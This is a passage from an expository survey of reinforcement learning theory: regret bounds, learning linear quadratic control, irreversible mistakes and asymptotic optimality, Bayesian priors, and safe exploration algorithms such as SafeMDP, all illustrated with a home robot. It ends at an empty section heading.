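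The penalty discourages the algorithm from choosing models with imagined high-reward states that are very hard to reach. If the robot gets a reward of 0.5 per step while waiting for a one-in-a-million chance, at each step, of entering a state that gives 1 per step from then on, that state is worth about 500,000 more than its present one. The algorithm cannot choose a model with such a large span unless the penalty is tiny.

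The proof requires setting the penalty using information about a phase that has not yet begun. REGAL.C is a version that can be run, but the designer must supply an upper limit on the span. Bartlett and Tewari also proposed REGAL.D, which needs no such limit, but Fruit and colleagues report a major flaw in its proof.

Fruit and colleagues propose TUCRL, an algorithm that does not require knowing the span. If the robot has tried a state-action pair more than about √(t/SA) times, TUCRL assigns zero probability to transitions from that pair to states the robot has never visited. For the home robot, this threshold is about three tries after a year and ten after a decade. Because the threshold rises with time, TUCRL can later allow transitions it had ruled out. Its regret is of order D√(ΓSAT), where D and S now cover only the part of the house the robot can reach, and Γ is the largest number of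 next states any action can have there.

TUCRL's flexibility comes with a weaker long-run guarantee. In a communicating world, UCRL2's regret eventually grows only with the logarithm of time. Fruit and colleagues prove that in weakly communicating worlds, any algorithm that achieves logarithmic growth must first suffer linear regret for a number of steps exponential in the size of the problem. The robot cannot distinguish a state it will never reach from one it has not reached yet, so it has to keep checking.

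The proof for TUCRL also assumes that the robot can return to its starting state from every state it can reach, so it allows for rooms the robot can't enter but not for traps. Worlds that may contain several regions the robot can't leave are usually called *multichain*, and *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) notes that one trajectory may not provide data from all the relevant parts of them. Zamir and colleagues also study a criterion that needs no assumption about reachability because, like Kakade's definition of a mistake, it scores the robot from the states it actually visits, even if they are inside a trap.

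### Regret in one particular house

The bounds so far cover the worst house of a given size. *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Boone and Maillard, 2025) instead bounds the regret that is unavoidable in one particular house M. It considers learners whose regret grows more slowly than any positive power of T in every house of a given class, which excludes a robot that happens to start with the right policy. For such a learner, expected regret is at least about K(M) · log T when T is large.

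K(M) is the least regret the robot can incur while gathering enough evidence against every rival house. A rival house matches the real one along the routes that optimal policies keep using, but it has different optimal policies. In the two-corridor example, the right corridor is faster in the rival house. If trip times follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20 seconds, the standard formula gives a K of 80 seconds. Over ten years and 73,000 trips, the robot then has to check the slow corridor on about 90 trips, which adds a total delay of 15 minutes.

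A whole house is harder because the robot has to travel to gather evidence. Boone and Maillard show that computing K(M) is intractable in general. They also find that the learner must visit every part of the house that some optimal policy keeps using, a number of times that grows faster than logarithmically, which they call co-exploration.

*Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (Boone, 2025) gives an algorithm whose regret matches the lower bound, K(M) · log T, to leading order. The algorithm repeatedly estimates K(M) and divides its time between testing poor actions, revisiting all the optimal regions and collecting reward. A very small change in the house can make K(M) jump, so Boone smooths the estimate. The result holds as T goes to infinity, and the lower-order terms could dominate for longer than any robot lasts.

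The timing of the regret also matters to an owner. UCRL2 ends a phase only when some count has doubled. If the robot has used the slow corridor 100 times and returns to test it, the test can last another 100 trips, or five days. After 1,000 uses, it can last 50 days. Boone and Gaujal (2025), in *Logarithmic regret of exploration in average reward Markov decision processes*, measure the effect of such tests with the regret of exploration, which is the expected loss over the T steps after an algorithm drops an optimal policy to explore. They prove that the doubling rule makes this regret grow in proportion to T in a broad class of worlds. Their theorem applies to UCRL2 and, with small adjustments in some cases, to REGAL and PMEVI-DT.

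An alternative to the doubling rule ends an episode once a visit count has grown by a fraction that shrinks over time. Total regret stays about as low as with doubling, while the regret of exploration becomes logarithmic. In simulations, the spells of poor behaviour are much shorter. The proof covers worlds in which every policy keeps visiting every state, and communicating worlds in which the designer tells the robot beforehand which next states each action can lead to.

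## Linear control: a case in which near-optimal behaviour can be learned

The figures for R-MAX and UCRL2 are so large because, in the worst case, nothing the robot learns about one state helps it in another. A machine that obeys a linear law is much easier to learn, because every movement gives information about all the others.

Suppose the home robot balances on two wheels, and its wheel controller acts 30 times a second. Let x be the lean of its body in tenths of a degree. A simple model is

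x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·u(t) + w(t),

where u is the push from the wheels and w is a random disturbance with a variance of 1. (A real balancing robot would also have to track how fast it is tipping.) Take a = 1.1 and b = 1. Without control, the lean grows by 10% per step, or about 117-fold in 50 steps. A lean of 0.1 degrees becomes nearly 12 degrees in 1.7 seconds.

Each step costs x² + u², so the robot should stay upright without pushing too hard. Control engineers call this problem the linear quadratic regulator (LQR). In general, x is a list of d_x numbers, u is a list of d_u numbers, and matrices A and B replace a and b. If the engineer knows A and B, a standard equation gives the optimal policy, which has the form u = Kx. In the example, K is about −0.70. Each step then leaves about 40% of the previous lean, and the average cost is 1.77 per step. Regret is defined as for UCRL2, but it counts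 extra cost instead of lost reward.

An arm with seven joints has 14 state variables (an angle and a speed for each joint) and is controlled by seven torques. Near any one posture, its motion is roughly linear and can be approximated using the matrices A and B, which have 294 entries in total. A table that divided each state variable into only ten levels would need 10¹⁴ states.

### Learning while balancing

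*Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR* (Simchowitz and Foster, 2020) analyses a simple algorithm that learns A and B in one continuous run.

1. Start with a controller K₀ that keeps the machine stable, even if it is far from optimal, and add random noise to every action.
2. Work in phases, each twice as long as the last. After each phase, fit A and B by least squares, which means choosing the values that best predict the observed next states.
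3. Keep using K₀ until a test shows that the estimates are accurate enough to produce a stable controller.
4. From then on, compute the controller that would be optimal if the estimates were exact, and use it for the next phase. Keep adding noise, but shrink its variance in proportion to 1/√t.

Engineers call the fourth step certainty equivalence. The exploration is purely random, which fails badly on Langford's chain of states, where the reward comes only after a long series of correct choices. A linear machine doesn't pose this problem, because each push visibly affects the motion and small improvements to the controller produce small improvements in performance.

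### Why regret grows as √T

Small errors in the controller raise the cost only slightly. If the balancing robot uses K = −0.6 instead of −0.70, its cost per step rises by about 0.04. If it uses −0.5, the cost rises by about 0.18. Doubling the error roughly quadruples the increase, because the cost curve is flat at its lowest point. Simchowitz and Foster disproved a conjecture that total regret grows only with the logarithm of T. The conjecture was plausible because the squared error of an estimate normally shrinks as 1/t.

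A robot that behaves well collects poor data. Suppose it always uses K = −0.7. On the machine with a = 1.1 and b = 1, the lean follows x(t+1) = 0.4·x(t) + w(t). On a second machine, with a = 0.75 and b = 0.5, it follows the same equation, because 0.75 − 0.5·0.7 is also 0.4. The robot therefore cannot tell which machine it has, however much data it collects with this controller. The best K for the second machine is about −0.44, so a robot that stays at −0.7 there performs about 7% worse than it could, forever.

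To distinguish the two machines, the robot has to deviate from its controller. Adding noise of variance σ² increases the loss on every step by an amount proportional to σ², but reduces the squared error of the estimates to about 1/(σ²t) after t steps. The combined loss from noise and estimation error is smallest when σ² is about 1/√t. The loss per step is then also about 1/√t, which adds up to order √T over T steps.

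Simchowitz and Foster prove that the best possible regret is of order √(d_u²·d_x·T), ignoring logarithms. This is 26 times as large for the seven-joint arm as for the balancing robot. The lower bound for UCRL2 used a house built to be difficult, whereas this one holds near almost every linear machine. An algorithm that does well on one machine must incur this much regret on some close neighbour, and the longer the run, the closer that neighbour can be.

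*Logarithmic Regret for Learning Linear Quadratic Regulators Efficiently* (Cassel, Cohen and Koren, 2020) shows that expected regret can be reduced from order √T to order log² T if the robot knows B, the effect of its own pushes. The robot can then subtract that effect from what it observes, and ordinary disturbances provide enough variety to learn A. The balancing robot is in this easier situation if b = 1 is printed on its motor's data sheet. The paper also proves that regret of order √T can be unavoidable if the robot knows A but not B. This happens when the best K is close to zero, even if the state is a single number.

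Simchowitz and Foster's upper bound includes factors that depend on the machine. For the balancing robot with K₀ = −1 and the theorem's unstated constant set to 1, the guaranteed average loss falls below 10% of the optimal cost after about 500 working days. Nearly all of that time comes from the bound on the start-up phase, since the √T term alone falls below 10% in about two hours. These are worst-case figures, but they are within the life of a robot, whereas even the ideal formula gave 9,700 years for the home robot's 102,400 states.

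### The controller that has to come first

The algorithm needs K₀ before it has learned anything. A controller is stable if |a + bK| is below 1, so with a = 1.1 and b = 1, any K between −2.1 and −0.1 is stable. If the designer knows that b = 1, finding a stable K₀ is easy, since K₀ = −1 works for every a between 0 and 2.

Now suppose the motor is wired backwards, so that b = −1. The same controller multiplies the lean by 2.1 at every step, so a lean of 0.1 degrees grows to more than 8 degrees in a fifth of a second. No single K₀ works for both wirings, because one needs a negative K and the other a positive one. The robot could find out which way the motor turns by pushing once and watching, but a disturbance may hide the effect of a small push, and a large push in the wrong direction may knock the robot over.

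In the proof, K₀ keeps the lean bounded while the robot gathers its first data, and it can also be a fallback later. Cassel and colleagues note that earlier analyses left a small probability that the algorithm would fail with enormous regret. Their algorithm returns to K₀ permanently if the state or the new controller exceeds a limit, which keeps the expected regret low.

K₀ therefore plays much the same role as the finite diameter in UCRL2's guarantee. The robot can return from any lean to states where it performs well, so no mistake has a permanent effect. Methods for safe exploration assume something similar when they start from a set of states already known to be safe.

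Chen and Hazan (2020), in *Black-Box Control for Linear Dynamical Systems*, work out what learning costs without K₀, in a single run with no resets. Their algorithm pushes each input in turn, so hard that the response drowns out any disturbance. It estimates A and B from the responses, computes a stable controller, waits for the machine to settle, and only then starts to optimise. For LQR, its regret is

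2^O(L log L) + a term of order √T,

where L measures the size of the system and includes the number of state variables and inputs. The long-run rate is as good as before, but the start-up cost is exponential in L. For the balancing robot, the formulas in the proof set the first push at about 600 trillion times the largest disturbance. An engineer would choose a much smaller push, but the proof would then no longer apply. Chen and Hazan leave open whether an algorithm could achieve the same regret without such enormous actions.

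They also prove that every algorithm has a worst-case cost of at least 2^Ω(L). Their example is x(t+1) = A·x(t) + u(t), with no disturbances and a random matrix A. If the robot knew A, it could choose u = −A·x and bring the machine to rest in one step. But each step reveals the effect of A in at most two new directions, the current state and the current action. After d/8 steps, where d is the number of state variables, at least three quarters of the directions are still untested, and the part of the state that lies in untested directions has been growing. With high probability, the total cost by then is at least 2^(d/8 − 1).

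With 800 state variables, that is about 10³⁰. With the arm's 14, it is less than 2, and the proof applies only when d is large. The random matrix is also highly unstable, typically stretching a state about sixfold per step, compared with a factor of 1.1 for the balancing robot. The theorem rules out a guarantee of small initial losses that covers all linear machines, but it does not show that learning to control a small, mildly unstable one must incur large losses.

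Neshaei Moghaddam, Olshevsky and Gharesifard (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Linear Quadratic Regulator Without Initial Stability*, write that needing a stable initial policy "significantly limits the utility of these methods in practice". Their method avoids this requirement by building up a policy from finite-horizon problems, in which even an unstable machine has a finite cost.

*Adapt and Stabilize, Then Learn and Optimize* (Fisher and Annaswamy, 2025) needs neither K₀ nor exploration noise to keep the machine stable. Its guarantee covers machines whose inputs can cancel any error in the assumed dynamics. The designer must supply bounds on the unknown parameters and typically the sign of each input's effect, which for the balancing robot is the direction the motor turns. Other recent work keeps a version of the original assumption. For example, *Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards*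 (2026) starts from a set of parameters known to contain the true ones.

### Contact, clutter and new objects

Most of what a home robot does with its hands is not linear. In a linear model, a push twice as hard moves a cup twice as far. A real cup stays where it is until the push overcomes friction, then slides, and at the edge of the table it falls. The robot learns nothing about the edge from pushes in the middle of the table. A quadratic cost cannot describe the edge either, because it is the same for an error of ten centimetres in either direction, even if only one of them breaks the cup. No controller can repair a broken cup, so the assumption that the effects of every mistake fade also fails.

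Clutter makes this problem worse because each arrangement of objects allows different contacts, and each contact changes the law of motion. A new object may also differ in weight and grip, so the robot has to estimate A and B again. The √T regret guarantee holds only while A and B stay fixed.

Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in the tutorial survey *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, apply linear methods to a robot that makes contact with the ground. They trained a policy for Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot with six joints, and then held the policy fixed. When they halved the damping in the joints, as lubrication might do, its performance dropped drastically. They then trained a version in which the policy set target angles and an adaptive controller adjusted the torques to restore the original joint behaviour. This version ran well after the same change.

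To make it work, they had to depart from the theory, because a linear model cannot reproduce the feet striking the ground and the usual error signal became too large to be useful. They replaced it with the error in predicting a single step, and report that the guarantees for linear systems no longer hold after this change. The experiment suggests, without proof, that adaptation can help well outside the linear case, at least in simulation.

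### Stability, safety and efficient learning

Vernade and colleagues also question how much optimality matters. Reinforcement learning researchers nearly always aim for it, while control engineers have traditionally put stability first, because a design that is optimal for the model may fail when the real machine differs slightly from it. In the adaptive control methods that the survey describes, the comparator is often a reference model, a stable pattern of motion that the designer chooses. The controller learns to follow that pattern and may never identify the machine's true parameters. For the owner of a balancing robot, it may be enough that the robot follows a good pattern reliably.

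According to the survey, designing exploration that guarantees stability, safety and efficient learning at the same time is an open problem. These goals conflict in the case of the balancing robot. With K₀ = −1 and noise as large as the natural disturbances, the robot remains stable, but the variance of its lean doubles while it learns. Less noise would make it steadier but slow its learning. Stability also does not keep the lean below a fixed limit. If the noise follows a normal distribution, as in Simchowitz and Foster's algorithm, the robot will eventually exceed any limit, including the one at which it spills the soup.

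*Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2025) proves regret of order √T for a learner that must also stay safe, in the simple case where a and b are single numbers, as they are for the balancing robot.

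## Irreversible mistakes: the Heaven or Hell problem

The guarantees for UCRL2 and for linear control both assume that the robot can recover from whatever it tries. A three-state world shows why a no-regret guarantee needs such an assumption.

### Two doors

Suppose the home robot starts in a hall with two identical doors, each of which locks for good once the robot goes through. One leads to the kitchen, where the robot gets a reward of 1 on every step forever. The other leads to the cellar, a trap where it gets 0 on every step forever. The robot knows all of this except which door is which. Osband and Van Roy (2016), in *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes*, call this problem "Heaven and hell".

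No algorithm can guarantee an expected regret below T/2 over the T steps that follow the choice. Let p be the probability that the robot takes the left door. The robot has no data yet, so p is the same wherever the kitchen is. The expected regret is (1 − p)T if the kitchen is on the left and pT if it is on the right. These add up to T, so at least one is T/2 or more. If both layouts are equally likely, the expected regret is exactly T/2 for every p, or about 5.25 million in the home robot's first year.

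Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, credits Hutter with an earlier version of the problem, from 2005. It has two worlds that differ only in which action leads to Heaven, so an agent that always takes the same first action loses all reward in one of them.

Waiting doesn't help either. If the robot can stay in the hall for a reward of 0.5 per step, each step of waiting adds 0.5 to its regret in each layout, so the two regrets still add up to T. If scratches on the left door make it 99% likely to be the kitchen door, the expected regret falls to 0.01T, but it still grows in proportion to time because a robot that has chosen wrongly can never use what it has learned.

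### Asymptotic optimality

A more modest guarantee is that the robot eventually does as well as it still can. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, define two versions of this guarantee for worlds that need not be MDPs. They consider every deterministic world that a computer program could generate, including worlds whose rules change at a certain time. The agent may never see the same situation twice, so its policy depends on its whole history of actions, observations and rewards.

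Let V*(h_t) be the highest value any policy can achieve after the history h_t, and let V^π(h_t) be the value of the agent's policy π after the same history. Both values are discounted and scaled so that a reward of 1 at every step has value 1.

- An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if V*(h_t) − V^π(h_t) goes to zero in every world of the class.
- It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over the first t steps goes to zero. It may then go on making serious mistakes forever, as long as they take up a vanishing share of its time.

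Even these standards are hard to meet. Lattimore and Hutter prove that if the discount function is computable, no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in all of these worlds. Randomised exploration avoids this limit. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, cite an agent called Inq that is strongly asymptotically optimal with ordinary discounting, even in worlds that involve chance. They then prove that exploring this thoroughly can leave an agent destroyed or incapacitated.

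### The destruction theorem

The theorem is that if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable world, then with probability 1 any given event, such as the agent's destruction, either happens or becomes inaccessible. Cohen and colleagues call the agent incapacitated if its destruction becomes inaccessible.

An event stays accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed, computable course of action would cause the event with at least some fixed probability. For example, the home robot's destruction stays accessible if the robot passes the top of the cellar stairs every day and rolling forward there has at least a 1% chance of wrecking it.

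The theorem also assumes that, in the true world, the agent's value does not approach the maximum, as it would if the agent could get near-maximal rewards forever. This No Heaven Assumption holds, for example, in a house where the best policy earns 0.6 per step.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the robot rolls off the top step five times, survives, and never does it again. A second house could behave exactly like the real one until the sixth fall, then give a reward of 1 on every time step after that. A program could generate this house, so the guarantee has to cover it. The robot never takes the sixth fall, so it has the same experiences and behaves the same way in both houses. In the second house, it passes the stairs every day and could get a value of 1 by rolling forward, but its own value stays clearly below 1. This gap never closes, which contradicts asymptotic optimality.

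The same argument works for any number of falls, so the robot must keep rolling off the step forever. (For longer courses of action, the proof extends the argument one action at a time.) With a 1% risk each time, the robot has at most a 37% chance of surviving 100 falls, a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000, and zero chance of surviving infinitely many.

A similar theorem holds for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, except that the dangerous situation has to make up a lasting fraction of the agent's time. Theorists already knew that algorithms designed for low regret in worlds without traps fall into traps where they exist. Cohen and colleagues show that asymptotic optimality, a much weaker requirement than low regret, is also enough to destroy the agent.

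### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem gives no time by which the robot will be destroyed. Engineers could make the robot follow a fixed, safe routine for 105 million steps, or ten working years, and then switch to Inq. This robot would still be asymptotically optimal, and it would reach the end of its service life undamaged. Asymptotic optimality therefore guarantees its owner nothing during those ten years.

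The result also depends on covering every computable world, including the strange house where the sixth fall brings endless reward. A designer could reasonably exclude that house, but assuming that the rules never change would not be enough to keep the robot off the stairs. R-MAX makes that assumption and still sends the robot down them in the five-state house, because some other house with fixed rules has a reward at the bottom. The designer has to exclude the worlds in which going down the stairs brings reward, which requires some prior knowledge about stairs.

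Incapacitation may also be harmless. If the owner fits a gate at the top of the stairs, the robot can no longer fall down them, and it loses nothing it needs. Cohen and colleagues concede that "incapacitated" is the wrong word for a chess program that cannot destroy itself. But they argue that an advanced agent in the real world would lose a great deal if it had no means of self-destruction, and point out that even a pen gives a psychiatric patient such a means. A home robot is somewhere in between. The owner can gate the stairs without making it less useful, but if it also cannot reach the hob, the bath or the street, it can do few jobs.

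A designer could also try to violate the No Heaven Assumption by setting rewards so that ordinary good service earns the maximum. A robot that recognised this would have no reason to explore further. Cohen and colleagues say this basically amounts to freezing its policy. The asymptotically optimal agents they review would keep exploring anyway.

### Whose states count

A wrecked robot still satisfies the definition of asymptotic optimality, because the definition compares it with the best policy from its current situation, and no policy can make a wrecked robot act. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that an agent counts as asymptotically optimal even if it deliberately enters a "hell" it cannot leave. They consider this apparently unavoidable when agents learn in worlds where some mistakes are permanent, and note that PAC algorithms for MDPs have the same problem.

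Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, separate the two ways of scoring an agent with a simple piece of algebra. Let s_t and a_t be the agent's states and actions, and let s*_t be the states that a comparator with policy π visits when it starts from the same place and lives its own life. The agent's regret is the expected value of

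Σ [r(s*_t, π(s*_t)) − r(s_t, π(s_t))] + Σ [r(s_t, π(s_t)) − r(s_t, a_t)].

The first sum is the state-based regret, the loss from being in worse states than the comparator. The second is the action-based regret, the loss from choosing worse actions in the states the agent reaches. Suppose the robot takes the cellar door on the first step of a 28,800-step day, and no door gives a reward on that step. Its state-based regret is 28,799, but its action-based regret is zero because every action in the cellar gives the same reward.

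The definitions used so far treat this robot very differently.

| Standard | States on which the comparator is scored | Verdict on a robot that chose the cellar on step 1 |
|---|---|---|
| PAC count of mistakes (R-MAX) | The robot's own | One mistake in its whole life |
| Asymptotic optimality | The robot's own | Optimal from step 2 onward |
| Average-reward regret (UCRL2) | Those the optimal policy would have reached | Loses 1 on every later step |
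| Regret against a mentor (Plaut and colleagues) | Those the mentor would have reached | Loses 1 on every later step, if the mentor takes the kitchen door |

Hindsight rationality, a standard for changing worlds, also scores an agent on the states the agent itself reaches. Such standards are useful where the robot can undo its mistakes, because behaving well from any state then soon returns it to good ones. Where traps exist, the owner also needs separate evidence that the robot will avoid them. Scoring the comparator on the states it would have reached measures the owner's actual loss, but the two-door house shows that no good guarantee of that kind is possible without further assumptions.

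### Weighing the risk against a prior

Demanding good performance in every possible world may be a mistake. A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, a probability for each world it considers possible, and updates these probabilities as it learns. A Bayes-optimal policy earns the most expected reward under that prior, so it accounts for the risks of exploring. Suppose the robot can earn 0.5 per step from what it knows, and an untried action leads to Heaven with probability q and otherwise to Hell. A Bayes-optimal robot that is patient enough to ignore the delay tries the action only if q is above one half. It can therefore avoid the stairs forever and never learn what is at the bottom.

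The best-known agent of this kind is Hutter's idealised AIXI, which has a prior over all computable worlds. Orseau proved that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal, because it can stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues comment that, given their result, "this seems like reasonable behavior."

However, a Bayes-optimal agent may stop exploring even when exploration is perfectly safe. Consider an example adapted from Cohen and colleagues, in which a robot can either push a door or do something else for a reward of 0.5 per step. Pushing the door gives no reward while it is locked and a reward of 1 per step once somebody has permanently unlocked it. The prior assigns a 50% chance to the door never being unlocked, a 25% chance to it being unlocked already, and ever smaller chances to it being unlocked at each later step. The discount factor is 0.9.

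On the first step, pushing the door is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying, so the robot should explore. But if it pushes at step 100 and finds the door locked, the chance that the door will ever open is down to 1 in 103. Another push is then worth at most about 0.455, so the robot gives up. If somebody unlocks the door at step 101, the robot misses half the available reward for the rest of its life to avoid one more push. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

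Bayes-optimality also depends heavily on the prior. Leike shows how to construct a "dogmatic" prior for any computable policy, such as staying on the dock and tidying one shelf. This prior puts most of its weight on worlds in which any departure from the policy brings zero reward forever. As long as the expected reward from tidying the shelf stays above a small threshold, the Bayes-optimal robot keeps doing it and never sees evidence that the prior is wrong. This happens even though the prior gives every computable world some probability.

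In another of Leike's examples, an agent earns a reward for each binary digit it predicts correctly. With a dogmatic prior, AIXI gets only a third of them right, although random guessing would get half.

Even a sensible engineer might choose a prior of this form, because some such warnings are true. Driving into a full bath, for example, would end the robot's working life. The robot cannot learn from experience whether a warning is sound or a superstition, because either kind stops it from running the test. For a robot surrounded by traps, Bayes-optimality is a more sensible aim than asymptotic optimality, but the quality of the result depends on how much the author of the prior knows about houses. AIXI itself can serve only as an ideal, since no program can compute it.

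### Three ways out

Plaut and colleagues sort the assumptions that make useful guarantees possible into three groups: the agent can recover from every error, it has enough prior knowledge to avoid disaster, or it can get outside help.

The most common assumption is that the agent can recover from its mistakes, either through periodic resets or because of how the states connect. Osband and Van Roy list several conditions of the second kind, from ergodic worlds, where the agent can get from any state to any other under every policy, to the weakly communicating worlds that REGAL was designed for. Plaut and colleagues also include in this group methods that score the agent on the states it visits, since such scoring leaves out the damage from earlier errors.

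Leike's version of the assumption also covers worlds that are not MDPs. It compares an agent that follows the optimal policy from the start with one that follows the worst possible policy until step t and then switches to the optimal one. The world is recoverable if the difference between their expected future values at step t goes to zero as t grows. An agent's shortfall from the optimal value is measured in the states it actually reaches, whereas regret also counts reward lost by not reaching better states. Leike proves that in a recoverable world, an agent whose expected shortfall goes to zero also has sublinear regret, provided that the discount function meets some mild conditions.

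Whether an environment is recoverable in Leike's sense depends partly on the discount function. With γ = 0.99, the home robot looks only about 230 steps ahead, but it may need 1,000 steps to get back to the kitchen. Its house is therefore not recoverable, although it contains no traps. Leike suggests weighting the reward at step t by e^(−√t)/√t, which makes the agent look further ahead as it ages. After the robot's first day, nine tenths of the remaining weight falls within the next 13 minutes, and after its first year, within the next four hours or so. As this horizon grows, a 17-minute detour matters less and less, but a fall that destroys the robot matters just as much as before.

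Guarantees can allow for traps if they assume prior knowledge, but somebody must then know where the traps are. Some of the work that Plaut and colleagues review assumes that the agent knows exactly which actions cause a catastrophe. Other work assumes that it knows one completely safe policy and gets periodic resets. In the two-door house, one bit of information is enough. In a larger house, such knowledge covers only the dangers that somebody thought of, as with the engineer's estimates for R-MAX.

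With outside help, the robot does not need this information in advance. In the two-door house, it can ask a mentor which door to take, and if the answer is correct, it has no regret. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that leaves all exploration to a mentor, while the agent of Plaut and colleagues asks for help when a situation is unfamiliar. Plaut and colleagues measure regret against the mentor, who need not be optimal, so the value of the guarantee depends on what the mentor knows. If the mentor would take the cellar door, a robot that follows this advice has no regret by this measure, even though it spends the rest of its life in the cellar.

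## Safe coverage: a rover that must be able to return

A robot can extend its territory step by step, even in a house with traps, if it starts somewhere it knows to be safe and danger increases gradually from one place to the next. It can then use readings from safe places to predict which places are unsafe. Its comparator is the largest region it could explore without having an accident or getting stuck. A guarantee that the robot will explore all of this region is called a coverage guarantee, and it sets no minimum for reward.

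### A way home from anywhere

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, base their definition of safety on ordinary caution. Skiers avoid a valley that has no lift to bring them back up. Similarly, a robot's policy is safe at level p if the robot can get home with probability at least p when its owner recalls it. In symbols, there must be a return policy π_r such that

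E[ P(home | s_T, π_r) ] ≥ p,

where s_T is the robot's state at the random time T of the recall. The expectation covers everything that could happen on the way out, in all the worlds that the robot considers possible, each weighted by its probability.

Moldovan and Abbeel show that simpler definitions of safety fail. For example, individual states can't be labeled safe or unsafe, because the risk depends on how many times the robot visits them. If a robot has a 1% chance of falling each time it crosses a wet patch on the floor, one crossing is safe at level 0.98, but a hundred crossings are not.

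The definition also requires one return policy that works across the possible worlds, because a way back may exist without the robot knowing which way it is. If the robot drops into a hall like the one in the Heaven or Hell problem, one of the two doors leads home, but the robot has only a 50% chance of choosing it.

The robot also cannot plan with the average of those worlds. If a flap either always opens or never opens, with equal probability, then in the average world each push has a one-in-two chance of opening it. A robot that keeps pushing is certain to get through eventually in the average world, but in half of the real houses it would push forever.

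Deciding whether any safe policy exists is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel replace the safety condition with a stricter one that is quick to check. Their algorithm first finds the policy most likely to lead home in the average world, with a penalty for every move whose outcome is uncertain. It then finds the policy that gains the most information while keeping the penalised probability of return at p or above. The penalties can make the algorithm too cautious. In one small test world, it overestimated a move's 20% risk of stranding the robot by a factor of two.

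They also simulated a rover on a map of a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, divided into 20-metre squares. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only up to 5 degrees, so it could get stuck in craters. The table shows how much the rover reduced uncertainty about the terrain's height, measured as entropy, in 15,000 steps.

| Safety level p | Reduction in entropy |
|---|---|
| No constraint | 3,214 |
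| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |

The unconstrained rover learned the least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that applied the 0.98 level only to the average world did just as badly.

However, a level of 0.98 limits only the risk of each plan, and the rover makes a new plan after every step. If it took the full 2% risk on 34 separate occasions, its chance of surviving them all would be about 50%.

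### The SafeMDP algorithm

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) limits the risk over the whole exploration. Its algorithm, SafeMDP, assumes that the robot knows exactly where every action leads. Each state s has an unknown safety value q(s), and the robot must never enter a state where q(s) is below a threshold h. Because the moves are deterministic and q stays fixed, the hundredth visit to a state is as safe as the first. Marking individual states therefore works here, although it failed for the wet patch.

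The designer also has to supply the following.

- A safe start, consisting of one or more states that are certainly safe and among which the robot can move back and forth. It has much the same role as the initial stabilising controller in linear control, and a robot without one would need some other help, such as a mentor.
- A limit c on how much q can change per unit of distance, which mathematicians call a Lipschitz constant.
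- A kernel, a formula for how strongly the safety values of two states are related. Nearby states usually have a strong relation and distant ones a weak relation.

The kernel defines a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over the possible forms of q. After noisy readings, the process gives every state an estimate μ(s) and a standard deviation σ(s), which is small near the readings and large far from them. The robot treats μ(s) ± √β · σ(s) as a confidence interval, where β sets how cautious the robot is. SafeMDP then repeats these steps.

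1. Update the interval of every state with the latest reading. Keep only values that also lie within all the earlier intervals, so that intervals never widen. Call the ends of the interval l(s) and u(s).
2. Certify a state s if some state s′ in the current safe set has l(s′) − c · d(s, s′) ≥ h, where d is the distance between them.
3. Remove any certified state that the robot cannot reach in one move from the current safe set, or from which it cannot return to that set through certified states. The rest form the new safe set.
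4. Pick out the states in the safe set where a reading as high as the interval allows would certify something new. Choose the one with the widest interval, drive there by the shortest path through certified states, and take a reading.

The algorithm stops when no state in step 4 has an interval wider than a chosen tolerance ε.

### A row of cells

For example, a robot moves along a row of cells numbered from 0. The safety value must be at least 0 and changes by at most 0.4 between neighboring cells. The robot knows that the value in cell 0 is 1.0, so it can certify cell 1, where the value is at least 0.6, and cell 2, where it is at least 0.2. In cell 3 the value could be as low as −0.2, so the robot cannot certify it. Step 3 adds only states one move from the current safe set, so cell 1 joins in the first round and cell 2 in the second.

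The robot drives to cell 2 and gets a reading of 0.9 ± 0.1. The value is therefore at least 0.8 there, at least 0.4 in cell 3 and at least 0 in cell 4. The reading certifies two more cells that the robot has not visited.

A ledge now separates cells 2 and 3, and the robot can drop down it but not climb it. The last two columns show which cells the robot may enter after enough rounds to add them one at a time.

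| Cell | Lowest possible safety value | Level floor | With the ledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 0.6 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.8 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.4 | Yes | No, because there is no way back |
| 4 | 0.0 | Yes | No, because there is no way back |
| 5 | −0.4 | No | No |

Cells 3 and 4 have the same safety values as before, but they drop out of the safe set. If the ledge faced the other way, they would drop out because the robot could not get up to them.

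A one-way passage from cell 4 back to the start would make cells 3 and 4 safe to visit again. The robot could drop to cell 3, continue to cell 4 and return through the passage. But if the reading in cell 2 had been 0.8 ± 0.1, the robot could not certify cell 4. It would then have to exclude cell 3 as well, because the only exit from cell 3 leads through cell 4 and the robot must certify its whole route back before it goes over the ledge.

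Thin safety margins can also stop the robot. It can certify a cell as safe only from a neighbour whose value is at least 0.4. If the only way to the bedroom is a long passage where every cell has a value of 0.3, the robot will never get past the first cell or two, even though the whole passage is safe.

### The theorem and its numbers

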